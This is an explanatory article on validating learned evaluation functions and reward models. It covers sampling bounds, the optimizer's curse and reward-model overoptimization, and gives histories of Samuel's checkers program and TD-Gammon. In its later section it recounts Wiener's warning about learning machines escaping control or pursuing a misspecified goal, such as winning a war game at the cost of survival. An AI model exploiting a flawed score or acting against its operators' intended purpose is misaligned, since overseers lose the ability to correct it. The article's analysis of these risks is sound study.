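# How Learned Evaluation Functions and Reward Models Are Validated When They Cannot Be Checked Completely

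## What a learned evaluation function is, and what a finite test can show

An evaluation function takes a game position, the state of some system or a written answer, and returns a number for how good it is. Programs that play board games have relied on such functions since the 1950s because they cannot play every continuation to the end. Early programmers wrote the functions by hand. A learned evaluation function gets its numbers from data, which can be game results, the rewards a machine has collected, or people's ratings. A program then acts on the numbers, usually by choosing whatever scores highest. Developers also train language models against learned scores of the same general kind. In nearly all these uses, there are far more possible inputs than anyone could test, so the people who depend on the function must judge it from a sample.

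### The terms, on one small position

Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) is small enough to check completely. Each of the nine squares is empty or holds an X or an O, so there are at most 3^9 = 19,683 boards, and many of those cannot arise in play. In the position below, X holds two opposite corners, O holds the centre, and it is O's turn. The numbers mark the empty squares.

```
 X | 2 | 3
---+---+---
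 4 | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | X
```

O can take a corner (3 or 7) or an edge (2, 4, 6 or 8). Taking a corner loses. If O takes 3, X must block O's diagonal at 7, and X then threatens to complete one line at 4 and another at 8. O can block only one of them. Taking an edge leads to a draw. After O takes 2, each side has to block the other's threat at every turn until the board is full.

A simple evaluation function for O counts the lines that contain no X and subtracts the number that contain no O. This gives 3 − 2 = +1 after a corner move and 3 − 3 = 0 after an edge move. A program that picks the move with the higher count takes the corner and loses. Hsu's lecture slides, *Shannon's 1950 chess paper* (2025), describe how Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, compared such approximations with a perfect evaluation function. A perfect function takes only the values 1 for a won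 position, 0 for a drawn one and −1 for a lost one, while an approximate function has a more or less continuous range. On the perfect scale, O's corner move is worth −1 and the edge move 0, so the count ranks them in the wrong order.

A policy is the rule or network by which a system chooses its moves, actions or answers. "Complete a line if you can, otherwise take the highest count" is a policy. Search means looking ahead through possible continuations and scoring the positions reached. The standard form for two players is minimax. *Tic-Tac-Toe*, a web lesson based on Sutton and Barto's reinforcement learning textbook, describes it as picking the move with the best worst-case outcome if both sides play perfectly. Here a search four moves deep, counting O's corner move as the first, reaches X's finished line and corrects the mistake. In checkers or Go, a search usually stops long before the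 end of the game, so the evaluation function has to score the positions where it stops.

A value function is an evaluation function that predicts the final outcome, or the total future reward, from a state. The outcome depends on how both sides play. Suppose that after O's move both sides fill the five remaining squares at random. If O has taken the corner, O wins in 64 of the 120 equally likely orders, X wins in 44, and 12 are draws. If O has taken the edge, the figures are 60, 48 and 12. Counting a win as 1 and a loss as −1, the corner is worth about +0.17 to O and the edge +0.10. A value function that predicts random play perfectly therefore ranks the corner first, even though the corner loses to a player who sees threats.

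Developers usually narrow this gap with self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself or a copy of itself. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a backgammon program, TD-Gammon, that began with random weights and therefore played both sides at random. As its moves improved, the network learned to predict the outcomes of games between better players. The Go program KataGo is trained similarly. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes its network as having a policy head, which gives a probability for each next move, and a value head, which estimates the chance of winning. A tree search uses both to choose moves in self-play games. The policy head then learns to imitate the search result, and the value head learns to predict who won.

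A reward model is a learned function that predicts how highly people would rate an output, and developers use it as the reward in training. Suppose a beginner at noughts and crosses asks why O should not take the corner, and a language model writes two explanations. A person picks the better one. The reward model learns from many such choices to score explanations that nobody has rated. The rules of the game determine whether taking the corner loses, but not which explanation is better.

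Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a function was trained or tested on and those it receives in use. The change from random opponents to competent ones is one example.

### How many inputs there are

Even checkers, a simpler game than chess, has too many positions to check them all by brute force. In *Checkers Is Solved*, Schaeffer, Burch, Björnsson and colleagues (2007) give the exact number as 500,995,484,682,338,672,639, or about 5 × 10^20. They computed the true result of every position with ten pieces or fewer, which covers about 39 trillion positions, or one in 13 million. They thought a table for the whole game was impractical even with excellent compression. Tesauro says that backgammon has over 10^20 states and that exact tables are feasible only for certain simplified endgames.

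Go has far more possible states than either. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate of about 10^172, which is roughly the number of ways to mark each of 361 points as empty, black or white, including illegal arrangements. The number of possible texts is larger still. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000^100, or 10^500, different 100-token replies to a single question. Most of these are gibberish, but a reward model will return a score for each.

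| Inputs | Approximate number | Time to check all at a billion per second |
|---|---|---|
| Noughts and crosses boards | at most 2 × 10^4 | 20 microseconds |
| Backgammon states | over 10^20 | over 3,000 years |
| Checkers positions | 5 × 10^20 | 16,000 years |
| Go states | 10^172 | 3 × 10^155 years |
| 100-token replies | 10^500 | 3 × 10^483 years |

For some systems a proof can cover every state in a region without visiting the states one by one. Elsewhere testers sample.

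### What a clean sample establishes

Suppose the function fails on a fraction p of the inputs in some distribution, and a tester takes n inputs from that distribution independently. All n tests pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p at which a clean run would still happen one time in twenty solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. If n tests produce no failures, the failure rate is therefore below about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch (1995) presented it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* as a reminder to surgeons who had reported series of operations without a disaster, and credited it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. The approximation is good even for small samples. For 20 tests without a failure, it gives 15%,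 and the exact figure is 14%.

A million clean tests therefore put the failure rate below about three in a million. That is a strong result for a function that will score one input a day, but a weaker one for a function used inside a search. Wang and colleagues ran KataGo with up to 10 million nodes of search per move, and a rate of three failures per million would allow 30 bad evaluations in choosing one move. Over a whole input space, the number of possible failures is larger still. If the million tests were a uniform sample of checkers positions, the function could be wrong on up to 1.5 × 10^15 positions.

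O'Reilly's *Case Summary*, from a statistics textbook, also lists conditions for the rule: independent events, only two possible outcomes, and a constant probability. Game positions can easily violate independence. A million positions from 20,000 games come in runs of fifty similar positions, and if all the positions in a game pass or fail together, the tester effectively has only 20,000 tests and a bound of 1.5 in ten thousand. The number of functions tested also matters. Among 100 versions of a program that each fail at a rate of exactly 3/n, about five will pass all n tests, and the developer will be tempted to release one of those. The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated use, not the probability that this particular function is sound. Estimating that probability requires a judgement, made before the test, of how likely failures were. *The Role of Informative Priors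 in Zero Numerator Problems*, by Winkler, Smith and Fryback, argues for using such a judgement instead of relying on the standard bound when no failures are observed.

All of this applies only to the distribution the tester sampled. In checkers, by the counts of Schaeffer and colleagues, about 93% of all positions have 20 pieces or more, because there are so many ways to arrange a crowded board. Real games lose pieces quickly because the rules force captures, but a uniform sample of a million positions has only about an 8% chance of containing even one endgame with ten pieces or fewer. Even if the function were wrong about every such endgame, the million tests would most likely reveal none of these errors.

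### The selection effect

Choosing the highest score creates a further problem, which would remain even if the sample matched the inputs perfectly. The option that scores highest tends to be one whose score is too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that we should expect the chosen option to fall short of its estimate even when every estimate is unbiased. The encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces the paper's smallest example, in which three options all have a true value of zero and each estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, all of which is error.

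Usually the candidates do differ in quality, and selecting the highest score then favors both higher quality and errors that raise the score. Suppose each candidate has a true quality Q and an error E, independent and each standard normal, and its score is S = Q + E. The score has variance 2 and standard deviation 1.414. The largest of 100 independent standard normal draws averages 2.51, so the best of 100 candidates by score has an expected score of 2.51 × 1.414 = 3.55. Because Q and E have the same distribution and equal weight in the sum, on average half of that score, 1.77, is quality and the other half is error.

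*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the general rule for a learned score (the proxy reward) that equals the score standing for what is really wanted (the gold reward, Q) plus independent noise, E. When Q and E are both normally distributed, the expected share of an unusually high learned score that comes from Q is Var(Q) / (Var(Q) + Var(E)). Here both variances are 1, so the share is one half.

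| Candidates | Expected score of the pick | Its expected true quality | Expected quality of the truly best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

In this model, the pick from 100 candidates is still much better than a random one, and it gets 71% of what a perfect judge would get. But the overstatement grows with the number of candidates, and an ordinary accuracy test will not show it. The average error over all 100 candidates is zero, so a tester could correctly report "unbiased, standard deviation one" even though the error on the selected candidate, the only one anyone uses, averages 1.77.

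A tester who knows the ratio of the variances can shrink the estimate to correct it, in this case by halving 3.55 to 1.77. Smith and Winkler recommend Bayesian adjustments of this kind. Halving every score preserves their order, so the program makes the same choice but with a less inflated estimate. The size of the adjustment also depends on the case. In their 2007 correction to a simulation in the original paper, Smith and Winkler kept the finding that the disappointment shrinks as the true values lie further apart, because errors then change the winner less often.

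*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) uses the same normal model, in which the expected gain from choosing among K candidates is ρ times the expected maximum of K standard normal draws, where ρ is the correlation between score and quality. In the example above, ρ is 0.71. A score with that correlation ranks two random candidates correctly 75% of the time, by the standard formula 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. The expected maximum grows very slowly with K and never exceeds √(2 ln K), so adding candidates is a poor substitute for a more accurate judge. In one worked case, a judge that ranks pairs correctly 61.5% of the time needs 907 candidates to match the gain that a judge with 79.4% accuracy gets from eight.

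Some of this holds without normal distributions. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) proves that the best of K noisy readings exceeds its candidate's true mean by at most s√(2 ln K) on average, whatever the candidates' true means, for any zero-mean noise whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The paper measured single-run noise of 0.023 on its score, so the best of eight single readings could be too high by up to about 0.047 on average, which is enough to be mistaken for progress.

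Measured results can fall below what the formula predicts. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* warns that its conclusion depends on the idealisation. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a language model's scores had a correlation of 0.27 with quality among answers to the same question. The normal model predicts that picking the highest-scoring answer would recover 27% of the gain from a perfect judge, but the actual figure was 21%, with ties in 67% of cases. The normal model also implies that true quality always keeps rising with the score, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports experiments in which it did not. One possible reason is that the errors had heavier tails than a normal distribution.

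### How maximising changes the inputs

Suppose one input in a million falls in a region where the function gives an absurdly high score to something bad. A million random tests have a 37% chance of missing the region entirely. Now suppose a program generates 10 million candidates from the same distribution and keeps the highest-scoring one. About ten candidates will fall in the region on average, and almost certainly at least one will, so the program will choose a bad one. The same function fails on one in a million random inputs but on nearly every candidate the program selects, because the program selects for high scores.

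Training goes further by changing the source of the outputs. When a developer adjusts a policy to produce higher-scoring outputs, outputs that were one in a million can become common, and the next round of adjustment starts from there. The old test covered only the old policy's outputs. Fresh tests on the new outputs help, but they go out of date when the policy changes again. Self-play partly addresses this problem because it generates new positions as the program changes and trains on their results. Wang and colleagues expect self-play to have already found the exploits that are easy to discover. But positions that neither side has a reason to enter stay rare in the training data, however strong the program becomes.

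An opponent can also do the selecting. Suppose the line-counting program plays O against an opponent who moves first and at random. The opponent starts in a corner in 4 games out of 9. The program's count then leads it to take the centre, and the opponent takes the opposite corner one time in seven. The dangerous position therefore arises in 4 games out of 63, and in four fifths of those the opponent misses the only good reply and loses at once. The program loses at most about 1.3% of its games because of the flaw. Against an opponent who knows the trick, it loses every game, because it takes the centre and then a losing corner each time.

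The 1.3% figure measures average-case accuracy, which is performance over a distribution of inputs. Worst-case accuracy is performance on the inputs the program handles worst. For a policy in a two-player game, the usual measure of the worst case is exploitability, which Wang and colleagues define as how much the best possible counter-strategy gains beyond the value of the game under perfect play. Nobody can compute it exactly for Go. Training an opponent against one fixed program gives a lower bound, because the best counter-strategy does at least as well as that opponent. If the trained opponent loses, a better-trained one might still have won.

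### Outcomes and judgements

A value function's predictions can be compared with game results. If KataGo's value head gives a position a 70% chance of winning, someone can play it out. One game tells us little because the result is only a win or a loss, but about 2,100 independent games reduce the standard error to one percentage point. The measurement applies only to the players who played those games and to the position someone chose to test. Within those limits, the prediction's error is a matter of fact, and a large error eventually leads to lost games.

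A developer can also test a reward model by setting aside some human choices and counting how often the model agrees with them. The 3/n rule and the selection effect apply to that count as they do elsewhere. High agreement doesn't mean the raters chose well. If raters tend to pick the more confident of two explanations of the corner move, a reward model that has learned this habit will agree with them, and collecting more ratings from the same people won't reveal the bias.

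The table in the worked example had a column for true quality. For a value function, researchers can fill in that column by playing games, though this is slow and the results are noisy. For a reward model, no event supplies the true values, so researchers who want that column have to fill it with another judgement that they have more reason to trust.

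## Samuel's checkers program, 1955 to 1967

In 1955 Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, completed a checkers program that improved through its own play, and he demonstrated it on television in February 1956. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959) describes how the program learned and how Samuel tried to tell whether the learning worked. Every finished game gave a result that could have served as a check, but the program made little use of these results when it adjusted its evaluation function. It mostly compared the function's scores with later scores from the same function.

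### The polynomial and the look-ahead

In checkers, ordinary pieces, called men, move diagonally forward and become kings when they reach the far row. Pieces capture by jumping, and a player with no legal move loses. Samuel's program looked at least three moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately. When a capture was pending, it looked further, up to the 20 moves its memory allowed. The program thus avoided scoring most positions in the middle of an exchange, when one side may be a piece down only until its next turn.

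The program then worked back from the scored positions by minimax and gave the current position the score found at the end of the best line, which Samuel called the backed-up score. He usually allowed about 30 seconds per move. Scoring one position took 7.5 milliseconds, so the program could score at most about 4,000 positions in that time.

The scoring formula was a polynomial, in practice close to a weighted sum:

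score = piece advantage + w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + … + w₁₆t₁₆

Samuel fixed the piece-advantage term by hand. It valued a king at one and a half men and favoured trades for the side already ahead. Each of the other terms measured the difference between the two sides on some feature, such as how many squares a side could move to or how many kings it had in the centre. Some terms combined two features. The program used 16 of these terms at a time, choosing them from Samuel's list of 38 and setting their weights. Samuel wanted the program to invent its own terms, but he found no satisfactory way to do this.

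### One update, step by step

Samuel first tried to make the program adjust its weights while it played both sides, but had little success. He then split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha changed its polynomial after every move, while Beta kept the same one for a whole game. If Alpha won, or was ahead when the game stopped, Beta took over Alpha's polynomial. If Alpha lost, it received a black mark.

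1. Alpha scores the board and stores the score, along with what each term contributed to it.
2. Alpha moves and the opponent replies.
3. Alpha looks ahead from the new board and obtains a backed-up score.
4. The program subtracts the stored score from the backed-up score. The difference is delta.
5. For each of the 16 terms, the program checks whether the term's contribution had the same sign as delta, and updates a running correlation C between the two signs.
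6. The program converts the correlations into new weights, rescores the current board with them, and stores that score for the next comparison.

If delta is positive, the earlier board was probably better than its score suggested. Terms that had counted in its favour deserved more weight, and terms that had counted against it deserved less. A negative delta calls for the opposite. The correlation changes by

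C_new = C_old + (s − C_old)/N,

where s is +1 if the two signs agree and −1 if they disagree. N starts at 16 and rises in steps to 256 as play goes on, so later moves change C less.

The term with the largest correlation received the maximum weight, 2^18, and the others received smaller powers of two. In the list Samuel printed after 42 games, the exponents are nearly proportional to the correlations, from 18 for a correlation of 0.45 down to 4 for 0.10. The rule he describes in the text would make the weights closer together. The example below follows the list but uses only three terms and a maximum weight of 2^6, or 64.

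Suppose both sides have equal pieces throughout. Alpha has two more available moves than its opponent, is one point behind in control of the centre, and is one point ahead in how far its men have advanced.

| Term | Value | Old C | Old weight | Contribution | s | New C | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mobility | +2 | 0.30 | 64 | +128 | +1 | 0.344 | 64 |
| Centre control | −1 | 0.25 | 32 | −32 | −1 | 0.172 | 8 |
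| Advancement | +1 | 0.20 | 16 | +16 | +1 | 0.250 | 16 |

The stored score is 128 − 32 + 16 = 112. After Alpha's move and the reply, the backed-up score is 200, so delta is +88. Mobility and advancement contributed positively to the stored score, so their correlations rise. Centre control contributed negatively, so its correlation C falls from 0.25 to 0.25 + (−1 − 0.25)/16 = 0.172. This is half the new correlation for mobility, so centre control's exponent is half of 6, or 3, and its weight falls from 32 to 8. With the new weights, the earlier board would have scored 136, which is closer to 200.

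Samuel doubled the corrections when delta included a change in the number of pieces, and quadrupled them when delta was large enough to indicate an almost certain win or loss. Ordinarily, though, the update treats 200 as the better estimate without any evidence from outside the polynomial.

### Judging the polynomial by its own scores

To improve the polynomial, Alpha needed a trustworthy measure of performance, but the only one available was the polynomial itself. Samuel called this "a logical difficulty". Researchers now use "bootstrapping" to mean training an estimate towards a later estimate by the same function. Temporal-difference learning, the method behind TD-Gammon, descends from Samuel's procedure.

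His first answer was that look-ahead makes a crude score more reliable, as it did for the line count in noughts and crosses. He argued that a polynomial too crude to compare neighbouring moves could still detect a change in the two players' positions over a longer stretch. The updates were meant to make the score of the current board match the score at the end of the probable line of play. If they succeeded perfectly, he wrote, scoring a board would be equivalent to looking ahead to the end of the game.

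In a footnote, Samuel pointed out a fallacy in this argument. The program might keep only terms that never change and have nothing to do with good play, such as the number of squares on the board. A polynomial that counted squares would give every position the same score, so delta would always be zero and, by the program's own measure, there would be no error to correct.

Samuel addressed this by requiring the program to include a piece-advantage term that it could not alter. Captures change this term regardless of the other 16 terms. To keep delta small, the adjustable terms therefore have to predict gains and losses of pieces, and counting squares does not help predict them.

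If Samuel had reversed the sign of the fixed term, the program would have tried to lose its pieces, and learning could only have made it better at this "give-away" checkers. The deltas could have shrunk just as they did in the ordinary game. Samuel described the sign as, in effect, one of the instructions that define the machine's task. He said tests could determine it if the programmer did not know it, but the experimenter had to fix it.

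Piece advantage is only a partial substitute for winning. After 28 games the program still could not win with two kings against one in a double corner, an ending in which the piece count stays the same until the lone king is captured. Samuel observed that this kind of learning worked best when the consequences of a move soon followed it.

A second version of Samuel's program played endings better. It stored positions with their backed-up scores, about 53,000 of them by 1959, and looked them up in later games, which he called rote learning. This version had a different problem with two kings against one. Nearly every arrangement of the three kings is a win for the stronger side, so nearly every move leads to a position with a winning score. A program could therefore have the correct value for each position and still keep moving without winning. Samuel gave it what he called a sense of direction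 by slightly reducing the size of a score for each move it was backed up, so that nearer wins scored higher.

### Failures during learning, and the repairs

In Samuel's first experiments, the program changed its weights after storing a score, so the next delta partly measured the change in weights instead of the change in the game. The next update then responded to the previous correction. This produced oscillations, which Samuel compared to those in an electrical circuit with a long delay in its feedback loop. Rescoring the current board after each correction stopped the oscillations.

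New terms caused another problem. After one update, a new term's correlation would be +1 or −1, the largest possible size, and the term would immediately receive the maximum weight. Samuel therefore had the program treat every new term as if it had already been used a number of times, normally 16, with no correlation. The first observation then changed its correlation by only about 0.06.

With these repairs in place he ran a first series of 28 games between Alpha and Beta. All 16 terms started with equal weights.

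| Games | Alpha's wins and losses | Changes at the top of the term list | Samuel's account of the play |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 3 and 4 | at least 14 | extremely poor |
| 8–14 | 6 and 1 | at least 8 | improving steadily, still rather bad |
| 15–21 | 5 and 2 | 8 | "tricky but beatable", according to fairly good amateurs |
| 22–28 | 2 and 5 | at least 4 | approaching "a better-than-average player" |

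Alpha won 16 games and lost 12. Its worst results came in the last seven games, when people thought most highly of its play. Beta had been given Alpha's improvements along the way, so Alpha's record compared it only with recent versions of itself. Samuel expected Alpha to win less often as learning went on.

The weights had not settled either. At least 20 different terms had the largest weight at some point, and two returned to the top with their signs reversed. A term that counts strongly in favour of a position in one game and strongly against it in another does not reliably measure anything about checkers. Samuel concluded that the procedure worked and was surprisingly fast, but erratic.

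Samuel traced part of the trouble to weak opponents. Delta can be positive because the earlier board was better than its score, or because the opponent has just blundered. The program could not distinguish these cases, so it rewarded whatever terms had happened to be positive before a blunder. He made it respond more cautiously to positive deltas by changing only the terms that had contributed negatively if the stored score was positive. In the worked example, only the correlation for centre control would change. Negative deltas still changed every contributing term.

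New terms were also still reaching the top on too little evidence, so Samuel introduced one every 32 moves instead of every eight. A third change concerned credit for good moves. The program ignored small deltas, so a position just before a spectacular capture got the credit, while the earlier positions that had made the capture possible got none. Samuel let the program keep an old score, with the weights frozen, until delta grew large enough to count. He acknowledged that this could place the credit too early.

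Alpha could also get stuck at a local maximum, a set of weights that every small change makes worse even though a very different set would be better. After Alpha had received an arbitrary number of black marks, usually three, the program reduced its leading weight to zero to move it away from those weights. Samuel could also restore an earlier polynomial by hand. For the second series, he required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta copied it, because a single win might be luck.

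In the second series of 28 games, Alpha won 18, lost 4 and drew 6. Samuel thought the learning was much more stable, but warned that the results were not strictly comparable with those of the first series. Beta now copied Alpha less often by design, and for part of the series a programming error stopped it copying Alpha at all. An opponent that stays the same is easier to beat, so some of Alpha's better record may have come from the error. Samuel also said he had run too few games to show that the procedure was completely stable or that it would always tend towards the best weights.

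### Comparison with masters' moves

The deltas and the games against Beta were both internal to the program. For an outside check, Samuel had it follow published games between masters and rate the legal moves at each turn. He then computed

C = (L − H)/(L + H),

where L is the number of moves that the program rated below the master's move and H is the number it rated above. Suppose there are seven alternatives to the master's move, and the program rates five of them lower and two higher. C is then 3/7, or 0.43. A program that ranked moves at random would average about 0. This C is separate from the correlations in the update, although Samuel used the same letter.

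In 1959 Samuel used the measure to choose a fixed four-term polynomial for the rote-learning version. The candidates scored from 0.2 to about 0.6, and he chose the one with the highest score. A score of 0.6 means that the program ranks 80% of the alternatives below the master's move. The measure tests how the program ranks moves in positions that masters reach. It is less informative about the strange positions a search visits, and it counts a good alternative as a mistake if the program ranks it above the master's move.

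By 1967 Samuel was using masters' moves to train the program as well as to test it. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* describes a library of about 250,000 positions from master play. For each feature, Samuel counted how often the master's move had a higher or lower value than the alternatives, calculated C from the counts, and used C as the feature's weight. This method avoided what he called the "unreliable techniques" of assigning credit through delta. It was also much faster, processing 300 to 600 moves a minute compared with roughly one in ordinary play.

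Samuel came to think it was wrong to assume that the features could be added up. A strong back row may be worth more in some positions than in others, and a weighted sum cannot express this. Following a proposal by Arnold Griffith, a graduate student at MIT, he replaced the sum with "signature tables". In a simple version, five related features each have the value −1, 0 or +1, and a table holds a learned entry for each of the 3^5 = 243 combinations. Samuel's later versions combined the results of several such tables in further tables, with a separate set for each of six phases of the game.

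After about 180,000 book moves, the signature tables reached a C of 0.48, which means they scored about 74% of the alternatives below the master's move. The weighted sum reached 0.26, or about 63%. These figures are not comparable with the 0.6 from 1959, because Samuel now counted ties as errors and allowed almost no look-ahead. On a test set of 895 moves, the tables scored the master's move above every alternative 38% of the time. In another 26% of cases, exactly one alternative scored as high or higher. Since many positions have two good moves, Samuel estimated that the tables would choose an acceptable move about 64% of the time without look-ahead.

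The program's agreement with masters was weaker evidence than it had been in 1959, because the program was now training on it. Even after 100,000 book positions, some table entries were empty because their combinations of features had never occurred. Samuel explains that these gaps mattered even though combinations absent from the books should be rare in play, because a look-ahead search visits very many positions that no master would reach, and a few unreliable scores among them can determine the move. The program's own search caused this distribution shift, and the program played erratically until it had trained for a long time. Samuel reduced the problem by estimating missing entries from similar ones.

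The 1967 program also searched much deeper. It used alpha-beta pruning, which skips lines that cannot affect the final choice (the name is unrelated to the players Alpha and Beta). In Samuel's example, a search roughly ten moves deep would take about five minutes with ideal pruning and over 1,000 hours without pruning. Deeper search improved the play but made it harder to judge the evaluation function from a won game. Samuel found no good way to isolate the effect of his pruning methods, and relied partly on masters' opinions of the moves.

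### Human opponents

The program's best-known result was a win in 1962 against Robert Nealey, a blind player from Connecticut. IBM described him as a former state champion and one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* reproduces the game with commentary from a 1997 book by Jonathan Schaeffer, whose group later solved checkers. Schaeffer found that in 1962 Nealey had not yet won the state title, and that he had not played in the major tournaments.

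Schaeffer also checked the moves with Chinook, his own much stronger checkers program. The game was level until Nealey's 16th move, which left his back row open and gave Samuel's program a king for nothing. On move 25 the program made a serious mistake that would have let Nealey draw. In his published notes, Samuel called this move a "coup de maître", a master stroke, and declared the win certain. Nealey missed the draw on his next turn and later wrote that the machine had played "a perfect ending without one misstep". According to Schaeffer, nobody had pointed out the mistake on move 25 in print before his book, 35 years later.

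Nealey won the rematch by mail, with one win and five draws. Samuel reports the same score and describes a small experiment. A checkers analyst, L. W. Taylor, picked out the program's six worst moves, and Samuel had the program choose again with different numbers of terms in its evaluation polynomial. Increasing the number from 15 to 20 improved none of the moves, but reducing it to 10 produced distinctly better moves in two of the six cases. Samuel suspected that many weak terms could sometimes outweigh a good one. He noted that with fewer terms the program might have made worse mistakes in positions he had not tested.

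The program lost to the best players. In Samuel's account, the world champion Walter Hellman won all four games by mail in 1965 and drew one hurried game in person. The program's polynomial for those games had been trained on about 150,000 book moves. The University of Alberta's page instead lists four wins each for Hellman and his challenger Derek Oldbury in 1966, though these may have been separate events. Neither account includes a win for the program against a master, but the 1962 game left many people thinking that computers had mastered checkers. When Schaeffer asked in 1992 why a Canadian funding agency had rejected his proposal for research on the game, a member of the agency asked whether Samuel hadn't already solved it thirty years earlier.

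Samuel noticed that the masters who beat the program had all asked searching questions about how it worked, while good players who failed to win tended to be in awe of it and made little effort to understand it. Good results against those players were therefore weaker evidence of the program's quality.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the MIT mathematician who founded cybernetics, used the checkers program as an example of a wider danger. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) wrote that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, learning machines could become clearly better at checkers than the person who had programmed them. He thought they therefore escaped "from the completely effective control of the man who has made them". He knew they were still clumsy in the endgame, and blamed this on their use of the same strategy throughout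 the game.

Wiener's argument required only that machines be faster than people, not more intelligent. If a machine acts before its operators can understand what it is doing, they may switch it off too late. He imagined a learning machine that controlled weapons in a nuclear war. Nobody could train it on real wars, so it would have to learn from a war game. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of national survival. He wrote that we had "better be quite sure" that the purpose put into the machine was the one we really desired.

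Samuel replied in *Science* that September. Today in Science History's *Samuel Quotes* includes part of his reply, in which he wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and "does not possess a will". He argued that, apart from occasional malfunctions, nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's own, or follow from them by rules the programmer has specified. In his view, anyone who thought otherwise had to believe either in magic or that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

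Wiener had rejected the claim that nothing comes out except what went in, because people took it to mean that a machine must always remain under its maker's control. The give-away program shows how Samuel's and Wiener's positions can both apply to the same machine. A program with the sign reversed would follow Samuel's rules exactly, as he said machines must, but in Wiener's terms it would have the wrong purpose. Samuel could easily have noticed that mistake because he could tell a win from a loss at checkers, but Wiener was worried about cases where people might not notice in time.

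Samuel did not change his mind. After Wiener's death, he described Wiener's later concern about automation as "almost paranoid" and his fears as "largely unjustified" in *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981).

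## TD-Gammon and the use of rollouts as a check

Samuel's program learned mainly by comparing its scores with its later scores. TD-Gammon, which Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, made similar comparisons but also trained on the result of every game. It played nearly as well as the best human players. Experts then began to use the program to check moves, including its own, by having it play the resulting positions to the end thousands of times.

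In backgammon, each player moves 15 checkers around a track of 24 spaces, in opposite directions, according to the roll of two dice. The first to remove all 15 from the board wins. A player who lands on a lone enemy checker sends it back to the start of its path, while two or more checkers on a space block the opponent. A normal win scores one point. A win before the loser has removed any checkers is called a gammon and scores two. Either player can offer to double the stakes. A position's equity is a player's expected score from it, so a player with an equity of +0.1 wins a tenth of a point per game on average.

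### The TD(λ) update

Temporal-difference learning moves each prediction towards the next one. Tesauro used a version called TD(λ), which changes the network's weights after every move by

wₜ₊₁ − wₜ = α (Yₜ₊₁ − Yₜ) Σₖ λ^(t−k) ∇Yₖ, summed over k = 1, …, t.

- t numbers the positions in the game.
- wₜ is the list of weights before the update, and wₜ₊₁ the list after it.
- Yₜ is the network's prediction for position t. In the simplest version it is White's chance of winning.
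- α is the learning rate, a small number that limits each change.
- ∇Yₖ is the gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each weight on the prediction for position k.
- λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how strongly a new error corrects earlier predictions.

At the end of the game, the result z replaces Yₜ₊₁, where z is 1 if White won and 0 if Black won. In *Practical Issues in Temporal Difference Learning*, Tesauro set α to 0.1 and λ to 0.7 after some tuning.

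Suppose a game has only two positions before White wins, and each position's prediction is its own separate weight. The gradient of each prediction is then 1 for its own weight and 0 for the other. The predictions start at 0.50 and 0.60.

| Event | Error | Change to first prediction | Change to second prediction | New predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second position reached | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.1 × 0.10 = +0.010 | 0 | 0.510 and 0.600 |
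| White wins | 1 − 0.60 = 0.40 | 0.1 × 0.40 × 0.7 = +0.028 | 0.1 × 0.40 = +0.040 | 0.538 and 0.640 |

The first update is bootstrapping in its basic form, since it raises one prediction because another is higher, before the winner is known. If Black had won, the final error would have been −0.60 and the predictions would have ended at 0.468 and 0.540, so the result would have outweighed the earlier correction. With λ = 0, the win would have changed only the second prediction and affected the first indirectly, through later games. With λ = 1, the first prediction would have risen by 0.05 in total, the same as if the program had waited for the result and trained only on that.

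Training on results also avoids the fallacy that Samuel described in his footnote. A network that predicts 0.5 everywhere has no error between consecutive positions, but it is wrong by 0.5 at the end of every game. It can reduce that error only by distinguishing winning positions from losing ones. TD-Gammon therefore did not need a fixed piece-advantage term.

Dahl, who wrote the commercial neural-network program JellyFish, notes in *Rollout Techniques* (1995) that only the correct evaluation function both scores finished games correctly and gives every position the same value with and without looking ahead. Passing this test proves a function correct only if the test covers all positions, and self-play covers only some of them.

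### The network and its results

The network's basic inputs were the numbers of checkers on each space. A layer of hidden units combined these inputs using adjustable weights, and each unit converted its total into a number between 0 and 1. Four outputs estimated the chances that White or Black would win normally or with a gammon. In training, the network played both sides, scoring every legal move each turn and choosing the one it rated highest. Early games, played with random weights, often lasted several hundred or several thousand moves, compared with 50 to 60 in games between competent players.

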